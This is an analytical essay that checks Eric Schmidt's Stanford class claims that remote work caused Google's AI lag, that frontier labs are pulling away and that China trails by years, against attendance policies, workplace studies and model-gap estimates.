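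Schmidt's retraction didn't cover a second remark that drew criticism, his hypothetical command to copy TikTok and steal its music. Later in the class, he said he "was not arguing that you should illegally steal everybody's music". But he added that if the copy took off, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur would "hire a whole bunch of lawyers to go clean the mess up", and that if nobody used it, the stolen content wouldn't matter. Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted all of this in Fortune, but the headline mentioned the stealing and the clean-up and omitted his denial.

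The qualification doesn't change the advice much, because Schmidt is still suggesting copying without permission and hiring lawyers later. A product with no users can infringe copyright just as a popular one can, though rights holders are less likely to sue.

Schmidt is easier to defend if he only meant to describe how technology companies behave. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training AI on its articles, and eight more newspapers sued later in April 2024. Schmidt, who had worked on music licensing, told the students he expected such cases to end in a standard royalty, like the one musicians earn when somebody plays their song. In one large case, however, the company agreed to a lump sum. Anthropic settled a lawsuit in 2025 for $1.5 billion with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Anthropic could afford the settlement, which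 is roughly the outcome Schmidt described.

### The argument about Google

Brynjolfsson had asked why Google lost the initiative to OpenAI after inventing the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The last leaderboard he had seen showed Anthropic's Claude at the top. He had also asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and hadn't got a very sharp answer.

Schmidt replied that Google had "decided that work-life balance and going home early and working from home" mattered more than winning, whereas start-ups succeed because their people "work like hell". He told the students that if they founded a company, they wouldn't let people come in only one day a week. He added that speed matters more in technology than in most businesses because of network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join it, so an early lead tends to grow.

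For this to explain Google's lag, four things have to be true:

1. Google's staff worked largely from home, or worked short hours.
2. Its rivals' staff didn't.
3. This slowed Google's work.
4. The slowdown was large enough to account for the lag.

### Who worked from home

For two years before Schmidt spoke, Google had required more office attendance than he implied. In 2021 Pichai expected about 60% of staff to work together in the office a few days a week, 20% to work in new office locations and 20% to work from home, according to an email quoted in Dice's *Former Google CEO Really Thinks You Need to Go Back* (2022). Voluntary home working ended on 4 April 2022, and employees without an extension or permanent permission then had to come in three days a week, according to *Good riddance to work from home, Google’s former CEO says* (Lodewick, 2022). Schmidt welcomed the change at the time,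 so he presumably knew about it. In June 2023 Google began counting attendance in performance reviews and limited full-time remote work to exceptional cases, according to *Google’s union is speaking out against the company’s remote-work crackdown* (Prakash, 2023).

Royle (2024) pointed out in *Google’s ex-CEO blames working from home for the company’s AI struggles* that OpenAI had the same three-day rule. OpenAI asked for three days a week in the office even when advertising for a researcher on the architecture of its main models.

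Anthropic required less time in the office, with a minimum of 25% according to one of its job advertisements. In a five-day week that is a day and a quarter, close to the one day that Schmidt thought would ruin a start-up. Yet Anthropic made the model that Brynjolfsson had just put at the top of the leaderboard.

These rules are minimums and don't show how long anyone works. Schmidt's complaint was partly about hours, and there is much less public evidence on those. The best is a memo that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sent to the staff working on Gemini in February 2025. He complained that a number of them worked less than 60 hours a week and that a few did the bare minimum (Ma, 2025, *Sergey Brin told Google’s AI staff that working 60 hours a week*). The memo gives Schmidt some support, but Brin didn't compare Google with OpenAI or Anthropic, and plenty of hard-working people work less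 than 60 hours a week.

Comparing office rules in 2024 also can't rule out that working from home harmed Google in 2020 and 2021. OpenAI caught Google off guard when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, so whatever slowed Google had started by then, and the pandemic had kept Google's staff at home for much of the time before that. But the pandemic sent people home at other technology companies too. Schmidt's argument depends on OpenAI's researchers having been in the office while Google's were not, and he offered no evidence of that.

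### Does home working slow people down?

The Alphabet Workers Union replied to Schmidt that flexible arrangements "don't slow down our work". It blamed delays on understaffing, shifting priorities, layoffs, stagnant wages and managers who don't follow through on projects. The union represents just over 1,000 people in the United States and Canada, a small part of the workforce, and it wants to keep flexible work, so its statement doesn't settle the matter. In 2023, it had said that Google spread its teams over several locations, so an employee who came in might find no teammates there.

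The most relevant experiment took place at Trip.com, a Chinese travel company. Bloom, Han and Liang (2024), in *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance*, followed 1,612 of its employees, including software engineers, through a six-month trial that began in 2021. Employees born on odd-numbered days could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, and the others came in all week. Resignations were a third lower in the group allowed to work from home. That group's performance reviews and promotions over the next two years were no worse, and its programmers wrote as many lines of code.

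The 1% productivity gain that Royle's summary attributes to hybrid work is a guess the company's managers made after the trial. Before the trial, they had guessed that hybrid work would lower productivity by 2.6%.

Trip.com's schedule is the same as Google's, with three days in the office and two at home. The company assigned it by birthday, so the result can't come from keener employees choosing one arrangement. The result is good evidence that Google's rule wouldn't slow down ordinary programming, but weaker evidence about inventing a new kind of AI model, which lines of code don't measure.

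A study of breakthroughs gives Schmidt more support. Lin, Frey and Wu (2023), in *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*, examined 20 million research papers and 4 million patent applications from the past half-century. They called a team remote if its members were in different cities. They counted a paper as disruptive if later papers tended to cite it without citing the older work it built on, which suggests it had replaced that work. The chance of a disruptive paper fell from 28% for teams in one city to 22% for teams whose members were more than 600 kilometres apart. Members of remote teams also did more technical work and less work on coming up with ideas.

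This was not an experiment, and researchers who look for distant partners may be working on different kinds of problem. It also provides little evidence about the effect of spending Friday at home a few miles from the office. If the finding applies to Google, it applies most clearly to the distance between its two main AI laboratories, DeepMind in London and Google Brain in California, which merged only in 2023. They were more than 8,000 kilometres apart, and requiring staff to work in the office five days a week would not have changed that.

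In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023), Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais studied software engineers at a large American company. Before the pandemic, engineers in the same building as all their teammates received 22% more comments on their code than those with teammates a few blocks away. But they also wrote less code, especially the senior engineers. Working in an office may therefore improve training but reduce short-term output.

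Schmidt has since spoken both for and against remote work. Later in 2024 he told the podcast The Diary of a CEO that productivity is slightly higher when companies let people work from home. He said that he and the host might want everyone around a table, but "the evidence does not support our view", as quoted in ITPro's *Eric Schmidt admits remote work has productivity benefits*.

By September 2025, Schmidt was arguing against remote work again, according to *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns U.S. tech workers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). He said Americans had to compete with China's "996" schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. China outlawed the schedule in 2021, but he insisted that all Chinese technology companies still follow it. Trip.com is an exception, since it extended the two days at home to all its staff after the trial. Schmidt also argued that young people learn by listening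 to older colleagues, as he had at Sun Microsystems, and the study of software engineers gives that some support.

### Other explanations from the same class

Schmidt then gave two other explanations. He told the students that companies in his industry have often dominated one period and then missed the next transition, and that founders need to be in charge because they push people hard. His example was Elon Musk, who had left a dinner with Schmidt to fly to a midnight meeting at his AI company. Google had lacked that kind of pressure since Brin and his co-founder Larry Page gave up their daily duties in 2019.

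Microsoft doesn't fit either explanation well. It is older than Google, and neither founder was running it. Yet Schmidt told the class that its partnership with OpenAI seemed to have worked, although he had thought the deal "the stupidest idea I'd ever heard". An old company without its founders can apparently make the transition if it is willing to buy the technology.

After Schmidt left, Brynjolfsson passed on an explanation from people at Google. He said they had moved slowly partly because they thought language models could be misused or dangerous, until competitors forced them to move faster. The explanation is flattering to Google, but unlike office attendance, it accounts for how a company could do the pioneering research and then be late with the product.

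These causes could all have operated at once, and nobody in the class tried to say how much each contributed.

### Google's standing since the talk

Google led on context windows from the day of the class, but its general reputation took more than a year to recover. By December 2025, Fortune (2025) described Google as rising in the AI race. Analysts had raved about Gemini 3 the month before, and the company's shares had risen about 8% since the model's release.

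Doubts about Google had returned by July 2026, when Pichai denied that it was losing the AI race but conceded that it had to get better at coding, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*. The business was doing very well, with quarterly revenue of $119.8 billion and 82% growth in cloud computing.

In August, after delays and the departure of some leading staff, Google concentrated its AI leadership at its headquarters in Mountain View, California. Demis Hassabis, who had run DeepMind, became chairman, a more strategic role, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Brin had been trying to motivate the staff, as he did after ChatGPT came out, Reuters reported in *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026).

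Google tightened its attendance rules over the same period but kept the official minimum at three days a week, which was still in place in December 2025. Brin's memo recommended coming in at least every weekday. In April 2025 Google warned remote employees in some divisions that they could lose their jobs if they didn't come in three days a week, according to Paoli (2025), in *Google is tightening its ‘Work from Anywhere’ policy*. That summer it also tightened a separate allowance of four weeks a year for working away from home and the office, so that a single day now counts as a full week.

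Google recovered after tightening its attendance rules, but by the time of Gemini 3, Brin had also returned, the two laboratories had merged, and ChatGPT had ended Google's reluctance to release its models. The recovery therefore fits explanations that blame absent founders or excessive caution just as well as it fits Schmidt's. The troubles of 2026 are also hard to explain by remote work, because they came after Google had spent three years making its rules stricter.

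Google tracks employees' badge swipes, so it could get closer to an answer by comparing similar teams with different attendance. The comparison would still be inconclusive unless Google assigned the schedules at random, as Trip.com did.

### Frontier developers and China

Google's place in the race also matters to Schmidt's claim that only three developers had frontier models, the most capable ones, and that the gap between them and everyone else seemed to be growing. Six months earlier he had thought the gap was shrinking and had invested in smaller companies, and he joked that he changed his mind every six months. He now thought otherwise because the big companies were telling him that they needed $10 billion, $50 billion or even $100 billion.

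He didn't name the three, but he almost certainly meant OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. If so, he chose well, since they still led in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic made all the leading models in METR's time-horizon estimates, and Google was reorganising to catch them.

It is more doubtful that they have pulled away. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. That is a real lead, but one would expect a larger one if the followers were no longer able to compete.

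Schmidt's claims about China fit the same estimate less well. He told the class that the United States was a couple of years ahead and would probably get a few more years ahead, because it had cut off China's supply of Nvidia's best chips. He put the American advantage in chips at roughly ten years. The chip advantage may well have slowed Chinese developers, but it didn't produce the growing lead in models that he expected. By the end of 2024 he was saying publicly that China had caught up. The widest gap Epoch found was 14 months, so the lead was probably less than a couple of years even when he spoke.
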